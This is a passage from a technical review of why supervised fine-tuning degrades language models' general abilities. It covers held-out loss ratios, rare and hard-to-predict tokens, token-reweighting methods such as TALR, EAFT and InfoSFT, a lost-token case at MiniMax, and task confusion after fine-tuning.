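| Stage of training | Reduction in training loss | Reduction in held-out loss | Ratio | Part that doesn't carry over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 | 0 |
| Middle | 0.050 | 0.010 | 5 | 0.040 |
| Late | 0.020 | 0.001 | 20 | 0.019 |

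The ratio is four times as high in the late stage as in the middle stage, but the model learned less than half as much that was specific to its training examples in the late stage. That amount is also small in absolute terms. Reducing the loss by 0.30 raises the typical probability of a correct token by 35%, for example from 0.50 to 0.67, while reducing it by 0.019 raises the probability by about 2%, from 0.50 to 0.51.

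A small average change in loss can still matter if it comes from large changes on a few tokens. In the invented customer-service dataset, the formality rule cut the loss on the word "Refund" by 3.9. If the loss fell that much on five tokens per thousand and stayed the same on the rest, the average would fall by about 0.019. The ratio alone can't show whether the model changed a little on every token or a lot on a few.

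A ratio with a tiny denominator is also imprecise. If the late held-out reduction of 0.001 is uncertain by 0.0005 in either direction, the true ratio could be from 13 to 40. If the held-out loss stops falling, the ratio has no meaning.

The training schedule may have made the late reductions in loss small. Fu and colleagues list a cosine schedule that lowers the learning rate to zero. If one such schedule covered the whole run, the average learning rate during the ninth portion was about 1% of the maximum. The model would then have learned little during that portion, whether useful or not.

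### Which tokens improved

The training and held-out sets contain different texts, so comparing them token by token means matching vocabulary items. For example, one can ask how much the model's predictions of "office" improved on average in the training set, and how much in the held-out portion. Fu and colleagues compared these improvements using Spearman's rank correlation. It ranks the tokens by improvement on each set, then takes the difference d between each token's two ranks. For n tokens without ties, the formula is:

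ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and a value near 0 means they are unrelated. With five tokens, if two neighbours swap places between the rankings, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9. If the tokens ranked 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on the training set are ranked 4, 2, 1, 5 and 3 on the held-out set, Σd² is 18 and ρ is 0.1. In the second case, a large improvement on a token in the training examples barely indicates whether the model will predict that token better elsewhere.

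The correlation fell as tuning went on. Fu and colleagues also listed representative tokens whose loss had dropped sharply, with one list for 10% of the way through the data and another for 90%. Together, the lists include whole words such as "yes", "office", "negative" and "Saint", and fragments such as "decl", "egy" and "russ". The researchers attribute the late drop in loss mainly to "rare words and symbols" and take this as a sign of biases that don't generalise.

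The tokens are hard to interpret without their surrounding text. "Decl" could begin "declare" in a program or "decline" in an essay. The loss on it could fall because the model learned a programming convention, a useful word or the wording of one example.

The paper's abstract calls data biases "probably one cause" of the falling benchmark scores, while its conclusion calls them "the root cause", though still as a hypothesis. The loss measurements better support the abstract's more cautious claim, since they show what changed during training but not what lowered the scores.

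### Why the ratio misses dataset-wide biases

The held-out portion was a random sample of the same collection, so it contained the same dataset-wide biases as the training set. Suppose that, over one portion of training, the intended skill lowers the loss by s, a dataset-wide bias lowers it by b, and memorised details lower it by m. The held-out loss falls by s and b but not by m:

ratio = (s + b + m) / (s + b) = 1 + m / (s + b)

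With s = 0.001, b = 0 and m = 0.019, the ratio is 20. Raising b alone to 0.009 lowers it to 2.9. Learning a dataset-wide bias therefore brings the ratio closer to 1, the value supposed to indicate healthy learning.

ShareGPT makes up about a third of TÜLU-V2-mix, so a random tenth of the collection includes roughly 11,000 ShareGPT conversations. If the chatbots in those conversations tended to open with the same cheerful phrase, a model that learned to use that phrase would improve on both sets.

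A ratio near 20 is therefore evidence of memorisation. Fu and colleagues call what the model learned "biases and shortcuts" and cite research on classifiers. But the shortcuts in that research typically also worked on randomly held-out test data, so a model could have learned many such shortcuts early in tuning, while the ratio was still close to 1.

Patterns shared by only a few examples fall between the two categories. If five examples share a pattern, a random tenth of the dataset has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of containing none of them. Learning the pattern would then look like memorisation. With 30 examples, the chance falls to 4%.

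*Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* offers some indirect evidence that memorisation is harmful. It trained models to predict the prompts as well as the responses, which improved results on MMLU and other benchmarks in many settings. The method helped most when the instructions were long and the responses short, or when there were few training examples. The paper attributes the improvement to less overfitting to the tuning data. However, predicting prompts also gives the model more text to learn from, so the improvement may have had other causes.

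### Rare tokens would probably top the late list anyway

Even a model that learned only useful things would probably make many of its late improvements on rare tokens. Common tokens occur thousands of times in the first portion of the training data, so the model can make most of its progress on them early. Rare tokens also tend to start with higher losses, which leaves more room for improvement.

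Averages for rare tokens are also noisy. If the change in loss varies between occurrences with a standard deviation of 1, the typical error in the average change is 1/√10,000, or 0.01, for a token that occurs 10,000 times, and 0.5 for one that occurs four times. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a list of the largest average improvements will tend to include rare tokens whose loss happened to fall in their few occurrences. Early in training, real improvements on common tokens may be large enough to make the list too, but later they may not be.

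One way to check is to list the tokens whose loss rose the most. If that list is also full of rare words, noise probably explains much of both lists.

Noise could also lower the correlation. Suppose every token truly improves by the same amount on the training and held-out sets, and each measurement adds independent noise. If V is the variance of the true improvements across tokens and N is the variance of the noise, the expected ordinary correlation is:

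correlation = V / (V + N)

Early in training, the standard deviation might be 0.10 for the true improvements and 0.05 for the noise. The correlation is then 0.01/(0.01 + 0.0025), or 0.80. If the standard deviation of the true improvements later shrinks to 0.02 and the noise stays the same, the correlation drops to 0.14, even though everything the model learned still carries over. A rank correlation would also fall. In practice, the noise may shrink as the model's updates get smaller, so the size of this effect has to be measured.

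*Rho-1* (2024) found that token losses can move in different directions during training. It continued training a TinyLlama model on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text and measured losses on about 320,000 held-out tokens after every billion. 26% of the tokens went from high to low loss, 51% stayed low, 12% went from low to high, and the rest stayed high. Many losses that stayed in one category still fluctuated strongly. The percentages may differ for instruction tuning, since this was continued pre-training. Still, the results show why a single before-and-after comparison is unreliable for a token with few occurrences.

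### How LoRA limits the result

Fu and colleagues used LoRA with rank 16 on the three feed-forward matrices in each layer. For Llama-2-7b, this adds about 23 million trainable parameters, or a third of one percent of the model's size. At Morris and colleagues' estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter, the added parameters could store about 10 megabytes, far less than the size of the responses in TÜLU-V2-mix. Full fine-tuning could let the model memorise more, so the ratio might rise sooner or further.

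Full fine-tuning would also add a complication from the optimiser. Most developers use optimisers from the Adam family, which scale each weight's updates using a running average of its recent squared gradients. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026) argues that this scaling can bias the output layer's predictions of rare tokens. The effect is more likely with small batches and when β₂ is set to 0.95, which makes the running average cover roughly the last 20 updates.

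Fu and colleagues used that setting with batches of 16 examples, but their LoRA adapters left the output layer unchanged, so this mechanism can't directly explain their lists. It could have an effect if the study were repeated with every weight trained. The evidence for the mechanism so far comes from small synthetic problems and a small language model.

### Common tokens can carry the dataset's habits

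*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) compared how a base model and its tuned version ranked the possible next tokens at each position in a response. The two models had the same first choice at most positions. Where they differed, the token was usually stylistic, such as a transitional word or part of a safety disclaimer. The differences were larger near the start of a response.

This is consistent with the late token lists, because a model may adopt the style of its tuning data early, then make small improvements on rare words for the rest of the run. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* also compared rankings at the beginning and end of tuning, while Fu and colleagues measured changes in loss during it. But if a dataset's shared patterns appear mainly in common words, a list of late improvements on rare words is unlikely to show them.

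Models can also get worse at rare tokens. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, investigated why one of its models could not produce the name "Ma Jiaqi" after post-training (the stages that follow pre-training), even though most of its other abilities had not declined. A list of the tokens that improved most would not show this kind of decline.

### Measurements that would separate the explanations

A better version of the study would report the absolute reductions with their uncertainty, and would compare rare tokens with others of similar frequency and starting loss. It would also need a second held-out set from a source absent from the training data. For example, researchers could hold out all of ShareGPT and train on the other ten sources, much as Geva and colleagues tested on unseen writers.

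Each explanation for the late improvements predicts a different pattern:

| Measurement late in tuning | Memorisation | Dataset-wide bias | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on new examples from the training sources | Stops falling or rises | Keeps falling | No steady change |
| Loss on a source left out of training | Stops falling or rises | Stops falling or rises | No steady change |
| Rare tokens, matched for frequency and starting loss | Improve only in the training examples | Improve in new examples from the same sources | Get worse about as often as they improve |
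| Tokens at the top of the list when the run is repeated with another random seed | Mostly the same | Mostly the same | Mostly different |

A new source may also be harder or cover different topics, so its loss could stop falling for reasons unrelated to style. To control for this, researchers could rewrite some held-out responses in a different style while keeping their content. If the model improved on the originals but not on the rewritten versions, it probably learned the style.

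Researchers could also plant patterns whose effects they know in advance, such as a meaningless opening phrase in 5% of the responses throughout the dataset and a unique reference number in each of another 5%. If the account above is right, learning the phrase would move the ratio towards 1 and learning the numbers would raise it.

None of these measurements would show that the late improvements cause the fall in benchmark scores. Testing for causation requires changing what the model learns, for example by leaving the suspect tokens out of the loss, and then measuring its general ability.

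### Low loss doesn't guarantee ability

Even held-out loss can be a poor predictor of model performance. *LESS* (2024) selects instruction-tuning examples that should reduce the loss on a target task. In its experiments, accuracy didn't always rise as validation loss fell, including across checkpoints of Llama-2-7b. One possible reason is that the loss measures how well the model predicts each token given the correct preceding tokens, whereas a model writing a long answer has to continue from its own earlier mistakes.

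Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, found a large mismatch between training loss and ability. They collected about 500,000 mathematics problems and had two models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, write out solutions, keeping only those with correct final answers. They then fine-tuned four base models on each set of solutions. The training loss settled at 0.2 to 0.3 on the DeepSeek solutions and at about 0.6 on the gpt-oss ones. The models with the lower loss did worse on average across five mathematics benchmarks:

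| Base model | Average after training on DeepSeek-R1 solutions | Average after training on gpt-oss-120b solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 29.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 62.7% |

Longer training didn't close the gap in the two models that Li and colleagues tested for this. Allowing longer answers didn't close it either.

The token losses help explain the result. After training on the DeepSeek solutions, Qwen3-8B had a loss below 0.1 on about 75% of their tokens, up from about 55%. Most of the remaining learning signal came from a small share of tokens with high losses, often words that begin a new step in the reasoning. The average loss on a representative group of these tokens in the DeepSeek solutions, including "Perhaps" and "Another", fell from 3.5 to 1.5. The average for a similar group in the gpt-oss solutions,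 including "Thus" and "Check", fell from 4.1 to 1.8.

The gap between the two groups was much smaller than one would expect from the overall difference in loss. The DeepSeek solutions simply contained more text that was easy to predict. They also switched often between approaches, and the fine-tuned models picked up this habit. Because the habit appears throughout the dataset, learning it would also lower the loss on a random held-out portion.

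The two training losses in that study came from different texts, so the lower one doesn't mean a model learned more. *Benchmarking Protein Structure Tokenizers as Generation Targets for Language Models* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares models on the same general text. The researchers trained copies of a 9-billion-parameter model on a mixture of protein tasks and ordinary writing. The copies differed only in the set of tokens that represented protein structures. To check whether this training had damaged general ability, the researchers gave seven of the copies 350 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

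At the end of training, the seven models' losses on the ordinary writing ranged from 2.1663 to 2.1695, which correspond to typical probabilities of 11.46% and 11.42% for the correct token. Their MMLU-Pro scores differed by up to 3.7 percentage points, so anyone checking for damage with the text loss alone would have missed that some models were damaged more than others. The original model had answered 271 questions correctly, while the best of the seven answered 267 and the worst answered 254.

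The gap in scores may be partly due to chance. With 350 questions, each score has a standard error of about 2.3 points, and a question-by-question comparison of the best and worst models gave a p-value of 0.079. The experiment also used continued pre-training, not instruction tuning.

The length of the models' reasoning changed much more clearly. The original model used an average of 661 tokens to work through a question, while the seven trained models used between 331 and 379. The text loss couldn't have measured this change because it only scores predictions of text that people have already written.

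## Do rare and hard-to-predict tokens cause the harm?

Fu and colleagues' lists of late improvements suggested that rare words and symbols might cause the harm in fine-tuning. Testing this requires separating three properties of a token. It can be rare in the general text the base model learned from. It can be improbable in context, meaning the model gives it a low probability at a particular position. Or it can be absent or nearly absent from the fine-tuning data.

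A token can have one of these properties without the others. The LaTeX command for typesetting a fraction is rare in ordinary text, but a model halfway through a worked solution can predict it easily. "Perhaps" is a common word, yet it was among the hardest tokens to predict in the reasoning data that Li and colleagues examined. If a singer's name never appears in the fine-tuning data, it produces no loss of its own.

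### Why improbable tokens push hardest

A language model scores every token in its vocabulary the way a classifier scores labels. These scores are called logits, and the gradient on the correct token's logit is again p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives that token. The gradient is −0.01 at p = 0.99 and −0.99 at p = 0.01, so it is 99 times as large for the improbable token. If 95% of the tokens in a response have a probability of 0.99 and the other 5% have a probability of 0.01, the improbable 5% supply 84% of the total gradient magnitude on the correct tokens' logits.

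The gradient on every other token's logit equals that token's own probability, so training pushes all the alternatives down, the likeliest ones most.

A large gradient from a hard-to-predict token does not necessarily harm general ability, because gradients from different tokens can cancel out in the weights they share, the optimiser rescales the result, and a weight can change without affecting other tasks. Experiments that reduce these tokens' gradients and then measure general ability give better evidence than gradient size does.

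### Hard tokens in medical calculations

In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that six models gave to each token in the worked solutions of MedCalc's training set. Each of the set's roughly 10,000 examples pairs a patient note and a calculation, such as a clinical risk score, with a worked solution. The median token probability was close to 1 for all six models, although they did poorly on MedCalc's test questions. Lin and colleagues infer that a small number of hard tokens limit the models' performance.

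In the solution they display, the hard tokens are mostly near the beginning or next to clinical concepts. One is the number in "conversion factor, 3 mme/mg", which a model can't work out from the patient note. More generally, they attribute hard tokens to missing domain knowledge or to a mismatch between the solutions' style and the model's own. A developer would want the model to learn the conversion factor but might not care about the style, and a token's low probability alone doesn't show which of the two caused it.

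Their theory connects hard tokens to general decline, which they represent as an increase in loss on text the parent model already predicts well. For a fixed improvement Δ on the new task and a step size λ, the increase has an upper bound:

increase in general loss ≤ k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ

Both k₁ and k₂ grow with w × M_h + M_e, where w is the share of hard tokens, M_h is the largest update on a hard token and M_e is the largest update on an easy one. With the invented values w = 0.05, M_h = 4 and M_e = 0.05, the sum is 0.25. Halving the updates on hard tokens lowers it to 0.15.

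This is an upper bound, so the actual decline could be much smaller, and lowering the bound wouldn't necessarily reduce the decline. The derivation also replaces SFT with a simpler update that mixes the model's predictions with the target predictions, and it assumes there are few hard tokens.

### Giving hard tokens less weight

Lin and colleagues' method, Token-Adaptive Loss Reweighting (TALR), multiplies each token's loss by a weight:

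w = p^(1/τ)

Here τ controls how sharply the weight falls as the token gets harder to predict. With τ = 0.5, the weight is p². A token with a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.81, which lowers its loss from 0.105 to 0.085. A token with a probability of 0.01 gets a weight of 0.0001, which lowers its loss from 4.6 to 0.0005. The hard token's loss therefore drops from 44 times the easy token's loss to less than a hundredth of it. In practice, a minimum weight ensures that every token still contributes to training.

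The method sets τ to the median average token loss in each batch, so the rule gets stricter as the loss falls. At τ = 0.25 the weight is p⁴, so the weight of a token whose probability is still 0.1 drops from 0.01 to 0.0001.

Lin and colleagues tested TALR on three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and measured general ability with IFEval, GSM8K and a programming test. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, TALR raised the average general score from 38% to 50% and lowered the MedCalc score from 56% to 54%. The general score rose most for Qwen2.5-3B, from 33% to 55%, compared with 54% to 61% for Qwen3-4B and 27% to 34% for Gemma3-4B. With a learning rate one fifth as large, ordinary SFT already kept the general score at 69%, and TALR raised it by 2.5 points but lowered the MedCalc score by 3.3 points.

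In a more extreme experiment, the researchers blocked the gradient from every token with a probability below 0.2. The share of tokens above that threshold still grew from the first pass through the data to the second. So training on the easier tokens made some of the harder ones easier, which may be why TALR reduced performance on MedCalc so little.

### Does it matter how sure the model was?

TALR gives the same weight to any two tokens with the same probability. In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that the reason for a low probability also matters. A model may give the correct token a low probability because it spreads its probability over many tokens, or because it puts most of its probability on a different token. They call the second case a "confident conflict". In their example, the model gives "ball" a high probability, but the training text has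 "truncated icosahedron".

They distinguish the cases using entropy, the average of −ln p over the model's own predictions, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability. Their method, EAFT, divides the entropy of the 20 most likely tokens by its maximum, ln 20, and multiplies each token's loss by the result. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.05. If a single wrong token has the other 0.95, the entropy is 0.20 and the weight is 0.07. If the correct token and 19 others have 0.05 each, the weight is 1, whereas TALR would treat both cases the same.

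Diao and colleagues compared a fine-tuning dataset with text the model had generated itself, as in reinforcement learning. Nearly all tokens in the model's own text were either probable or in places where the model was uncertain. The fine-tuning data, however, had a cluster of confident conflicts, where the model gave the actual token a low probability and was confident in a different one. In a pilot run, they left out the loss on tokens in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy, which almost eliminated forgetting.

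They then trained three models on 19,000 mathematics problems with solutions from a much larger Qwen model. The first number in each cell is the average on three mathematics tests, and the second is the average on MMLU, IFEval and CLUEWSC, a Chinese test of what pronouns refer to:

| Parent model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary SFT | TALR | EAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 68.3 / 81.1 | 69.4 / 76.5 | 64.4 / 76.2 | 69.3 / 80.1 |
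| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 43.8 / 84.8 | 66.5 / 81.6 | 59.5 / 79.9 | 65.5 / 83.7 |
| GLM4-9B | 34.5 / 76.6 | 40.1 / 70.6 | 40.0 / 71.5 | 39.4 / 72.7 |

EAFT kept nearly all of the mathematics gains and prevented 78% of the decline in general ability in the smaller Qwen model, 66% in the larger one and 35% in GLM4-9B. Diao and colleagues call confident conflicts the "primary driver" of the decline, which fits the Qwen results better than the GLM4-9B result. In Qwen3-4B, most of the decline under ordinary SFT came from the CLUEWSC score, which fell by 10.7 points, while the MMLU score fell by 0.6.

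TALR did much worse here than in Lin and colleagues' experiments, but Diao and colleagues may not have run the same method. They describe TALR as focusing on hard tokens, which is the opposite of what its formula does.

The results in other domains were similar, but the gains on the target tasks were small. Training Qwen3-4B on tool use with ordinary SFT raised its score on that task from 60.5 to 61.4 and lowered its general scores by 6.3 points. EAFT lowered them by 3.6 points, but it raised the tool-use score to 60.8, a third of the gain from SFT.

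In an ablation, the researchers masked the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy. This prevented forgetting but lowered the mathematics average to 65.6, compared with 69.3 for EAFT. They conclude that confident conflicts carry information the model needs. But the mask also removed tokens that the model predicted confidently and correctly, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of removing the conflicts.

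The explanation for the harm is also less settled than the experimental results. Diao and colleagues argue that confident conflicts, where the model strongly expects a different token, produce larger gradients than uncertain predictions do. If the correct token has a probability of 0.01, the length of the gradient across all the logits is 1.40 when one other token has the remaining 0.99, and about 1.0 when 99 other tokens share it equally. A factor of 1.4 seems too small to explain why only one kind of token would be harmful. The damage may depend more on what the update overwrites, since a strong expectation is more likely to reflect something the model uses elsewhere.

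### Concentrating on the middle

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *InfoSFT*, start from the fact that a training response is usually only one of several good ones. If an expert would choose a certain word 60% of the time, training should raise its probability to 0.6, and pushing it towards 1 would overfit the example. The expert's probabilities are unknown, so the method substitutes a constant of 0.93, close to the average probability that models gave to the tokens in their own correct answers. The weight is:

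w = p × [ln(0.93/0.07) − ln(p/(1 − p))]

The method sets negative weights to zero, so tokens with a probability above 0.93 contribute nothing. Without this step, training would make obvious words like "is" and "of" less likely and damage the model's fluency.

Multiplying each weight by the error, 1 − p, gives the push on the correct token's logit:

| Probability of the correct token | Ordinary SFT | TALR with τ = 0.5 | InfoSFT |
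|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.07 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.009 | 0.43 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.65 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.081 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0 |

The numbers are comparable only within a column, because changing the learning rate would rescale the whole column. TALR gives easy tokens the highest weights, but those tokens have little error left, so its strongest push also falls on tokens of medium probability. InfoSFT differs mainly in giving moderately hard tokens a larger relative push. Under InfoSFT, a token with probability 0.1 gets two thirds of the push that a token with probability 0.5 gets, compared with 7% under TALR.

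Sabbaghi and colleagues trained three models on 100,000 mathematics examples and tested them on MATH500, a set of competition problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 53% after ordinary SFT and 70% after InfoSFT. The gains were smaller for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (62% to 66%) and Llama-3.1-8B (24% to 28%). The models trained with ordinary SFT predicted the training tokens more accurately but did worse on the test.

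To measure forgetting, Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on chemistry questions and, separately, on tool use. They varied the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, producing ten versions per method for chemistry and eight for tool use. A comparison at a single learning rate could favour a method just because it changes the model less. Across the range, they found that InfoSFT kept more of the model's earlier ability at a given level of performance on the new task. Ordinary SFT reached the highest tool-use score, but with more forgetting.

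### When the hard tokens are the lesson

In one of the same study's experiments, giving hard tokens less weight worked worse than ordinary SFT. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 70,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, which put their reasoning between special markers that the model had rarely produced. On AMC, a set of 83 competition problems, the model scored 44% before training and 52% after two passes of ordinary SFT, but only 48% after InfoSFT. With DFT (Dynamic Fine-Tuning), an earlier method that weights each token by p, it dropped to 38%. The model needed the improbable markers to learn the new format, and both reweighting methods gave them almost no weight.

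One pass of ordinary SFT followed by one of InfoSFT did best on AIME, a harder competition, scoring 21% against 20% for two passes of SFT. With eight attempts per problem, the scores were 50% and 43%. AIME has only 30 problems in this test, so the differences come from very few problems. Still, it makes sense for a model to learn an unfamiliar format before the weight of hard tokens is reduced.

A weak parent model may have the same difficulty with a whole subject. Llama-3.1-8B scored only 3% on MATH500 before training, 16% after DFT and 24% after ordinary SFT. The model probably assigned low probability to more of the mathematics at the start, so DFT, which discounts improbable tokens, suppressed more of what it had to learn. Diao and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit on EAFT, which would make it harder to correct outdated facts and any other errors the model makes confidently.

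In *Overcoming Prior Barriers*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the related argument that unfamiliar concepts need more training than familiar ones. They define a concept's "prior barrier" as the natural logarithm of the ratio of pre-training support for its strongest rival to support for the concept itself. In their theory, a barrier B adds 8B/ε to the number of examples that guarantees a given accuracy, where ε measures how well a typical example distinguishes the concept from its rivals. If the strongest rival has 20 times the concept's support, B is 3.0, and with ε = 0.5 the guarantee requires 48 more examples.

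The experimental support is thin. Wang and colleagues used the theory to choose 5,000 or 10,000 examples from a pool of about 300,000. On Mistral-7B, 5,000 examples chosen this way gave an average score of 51.5, against 49.3 for random ones. On Qwen2.5-7B with 10,000 examples, their method and random choice both scored 65.6. Dividing the examples according to the barriers scored only 0.3 to 0.6 points higher than dividing them equally among five skills, while changing another of the method's settings moved the score by up to 0.9 points.

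Li and colleagues' comparison of reasoning data is also evidence against a general rule that hard tokens cause harm, since models trained on the gpt-oss solutions did better at mathematics even though those solutions contained more hard tokens. The DeepSeek solutions switched frequently between approaches. To test the effect of this switching, Li and colleagues ranked those solutions by the share of steps that contained words such as "Perhaps" or "Alternatively". Training Qwen3-8B on the half with the lowest share raised its average from 57.4% to 59.6%, while training on the other half lowered it to 56.2%. Removing the longest fifth of the solutions instead lowered it to 54.5%, so the improvement didn't come from shorter solutions.

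This filter removed whole solutions, so it tested the effect of habitually switching approaches rather than the effect of individual words. A rule that gave less weight to hard-to-predict tokens would affect both "Perhaps" and "Thus", even though "Thus" usually continues a deduction.

### Less gradient from any token

The reweighting methods may work only because they reduce the amount of training, regardless of which tokens they discount. In *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, Kowsher and Chen (2026) limited the gradient by position, not by rarity or probability. The model processed the whole text, but to save memory, only the last M positions contributed to the update.

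Llama-3-8B scored 83.1% on commonsense questions after training on every position, 83.4% after training on the last 100, and only 74.4% after training on the last ten. It needed more positions for mathematics, where it scored 39.9% with ten, 79.0% with 100 and 83.4% with 300, compared with 82.9% with all of them. A smaller Llama model scored 78% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, after training on the last ten positions, and 44% after training on ten random ones. In models that process text from left to right, more of the text is available at later positions, which in these tasks are also closer to the answer.

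In a separate test, Kowsher and Chen trained a model on science questions using only the last 100 positions. It forgot roughly a quarter as much on four other commonsense tests as it did with full training, and did better on the science questions. Selecting positions without regard to difficulty can therefore also reduce forgetting. This makes the reduced forgetting from masking hard tokens weaker evidence that those tokens caused it, though the omitted positions may have included many hard tokens. A more direct test would mask random tokens that together supply as much gradient as the hard ones, then compare the forgetting.

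### Tokens that fine-tuning leaves out

Reweighting can't help a token that the fine-tuning data don't contain. MiniMax's model that couldn't produce the name "Ma Jiaqi" had this problem. The singer's given name is a single token in the model's vocabulary, and MiniMax found it in fewer than five post-training examples. When asked who led the singer's group, the base model gave his name but the tuned model couldn't, although it retained facts about him.

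A model stores one vector for reading each token and another for producing it. MiniMax found that the reading vector for this token had barely changed, while the producing vector had changed more than almost any other in the vocabulary. The gradient formula suggests why. A token that is never the correct answer gets no upward push, but every position pushes its logit down in proportion to its probability, and these tiny pushes add up over a great many positions. The reading vector gets a gradient only when the token appears in the text, so it stays nearly the same.

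The damage extended beyond one name. For 4.9% of the roughly 200,000 tokens, the vector that produces the token had fallen below 0.95 in cosine similarity to its original direction (1 means no change). Among Japanese tokens, the share was 30%. Some of the largest changes affected LaTeX commands, Wikipedia markup and phrases from Japanese blogs, all of which are rare in conversations. When asked to repeat the Chinese word for "land tax" three times, the model repeated a different word.

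MiniMax then added about 500 artificial conversations in which the model had to copy shuffled lists of 8,000 tokens, so that every token appeared at least 20 times as a correct answer. After this training, no token fell below 0.95. The model produced the singer's name, and Russian letters appeared in 1% of its answers to one Japanese prompt, down from 47%. This is good evidence that missing tokens caused the problem, because restoring them fixed it. It is unclear whether the repair helped with Korean, because the rate of stray Chinese characters was 38% afterwards and MiniMax gives the original rate as both 49% and 30%.

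Reweighting by probability could make this kind of loss worse. Once a rare token became improbable, its few appearances in the data would get almost no weight, while training on every other position would keep pushing its probability down.

### What follows for symbols and rare words

Mathematical symbols are unlikely to cause much harm in a dataset that uses them regularly. In Diao and colleagues' mathematics data, the model already predicted most LaTeX commands and expressions such as "4y" confidently and correctly, so they produced little gradient. Fine-tuning on a chat dataset is riskier because it contains few of these symbols, and the model can lose the ability to write them.

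Rare words are a more varied group. The confident conflicts in Diao and colleagues' data included the name "Jayden", the gaming term "modpacks", specialist vocabulary and noise. Training on tokens like these probably contributes to forgetting, since masking confident conflicts reduced it. But the mask selected tokens by probability and entropy, so it would also have included common words in unexpected places. To isolate the effect of rarity, researchers could match rare and common tokens by starting probability and entropy, mask one group in each of two runs, and compare general ability afterwards.

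Leaving all rare words out of the loss would be a poor response to Fu and colleagues' late lists, which don't show which rare words were confident conflicts. It would discard medical terms that the model needs and leave more tokens whose probability the loss doesn't push up, while words like "Perhaps" would keep their full weight.

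## How can a habit learned from one dataset lower instruction-following and reasoning?

After training on the invented customer-service dataset, a model might fail a formally worded arithmetic problem for several reasons. It might treat the problem as a refund request. It might recognise the problem but answer in two lines, as the company's staff did, and skip the working. Training might have changed weights that the model needs for arithmetic. If the replies were full of order details that the model couldn't have known, it might have learned to state numbers without basis. Researchers have found evidence for each mechanism, mostly in separate experiments, and several may act at once.

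### Mistaking one task for another

Prompts rarely specify a task completely, so a model has to infer it from cues. In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2023) proposed that fine-tuning biases this inference towards the tasks in the fine-tuning data. When they made prompts look less like that data, for example by translating them into another language, the fine-tuned models recovered some abilities they seemed to have lost. Only the prompts had changed, so the models' weights must still have contained those abilities.

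Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, use a similar idea, which they write as a sum over possible tasks:

Pr(response | prompt) = Σ Pr(task | prompt) × Pr(response | prompt, task)

Suppose a model solves 90% of the problems that it treats as arithmetic and none that it treats as refund requests. If it treats an arithmetic problem as arithmetic with probability 0.99, it solves 89% of arithmetic problems. If fine-tuning lowers that probability to 0.2 for formally worded problems, the model solves only 18% of them, although it still solves 90% of those it treats as arithmetic.

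Tang and colleagues measured how much general ability 19 fine-tuned models had lost compared with their parents, which were all instruction-tuned already. Eight were popular public models for mathematics, eight were public models for coding, and the researchers trained the other three to estimate the nutrients in a meal. The table shows some of the average scores:

| Fine-tuned for | Measure | Parent | Fine-tuned model |
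|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | IFEval | 71.3% | 52.7% |
| Mathematics | Writes the word for "answer" in the question's language | 90.6% | 50.2% |
| Coding | IFEval | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| Coding | Answers questions about a passage, or recognises that it can't | 86.1% | 62.5% |
| Coding | Reasons about actions and plans | 77.0% | 65.9% |
| Nutrition | Replies in the user's language | 77.3% | 1.9% |
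| Nutrition | Recognises that a query isn't about food | 98.8% | 22.6% |

Scores fell by an average of 33.2 points across all eleven measures of general ability, and by 23.7 points without the two nutrition measures.

The nutrition models' errors look like task confusion. The models trained for ten epochs on 40,000 English meal descriptions. The researchers then tested them on other queries by putting IFEval prompts into the nutrition template in place of the meal description. Although the template included instructions to point out irrelevant input and not to invent a meal, the models usually estimated nutrients anyway. The percentages are approximate because the researchers detected these replies by searching for phrases such as "contributes about".

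Their remedy gives the fine-tuned model's reply to the parent, which writes the final answer. This raised recognition of non-food queries to 98.0%, but the parent could already recognise them, so the result doesn't show that the fine-tuned model still can. When the fine-tuned models reviewed their own replies in the same way, they recognised only 17.9% of these queries. They may have lost the ability, or the template may have been such a strong cue that a second attempt didn't help.

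Earlier work traced this kind of failure to the format of the training answers. In *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (2022), Wang, Si and colleagues fine-tuned mT5 XXL, a multilingual model with 13 billion parameters, to label sentence pairs "True" or "False". After 300 training steps, the model answered 90% of trivia questions with one of those two words, even though each prompt included an example trivia question and its answer. After 500 steps, it did the same for more than 99% of English-to-German translation prompts. The researchers call this format specialisation.

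To test when the model learned the format, they also shuffled the labels in a copy of the data, so that a model could learn to answer "True" or "False" but not which answer was right. The model mostly learned the format first. At the start of training, the gradients from the shuffled and original data pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity close to 1. After 400 steps, the similarity was about 0.2.

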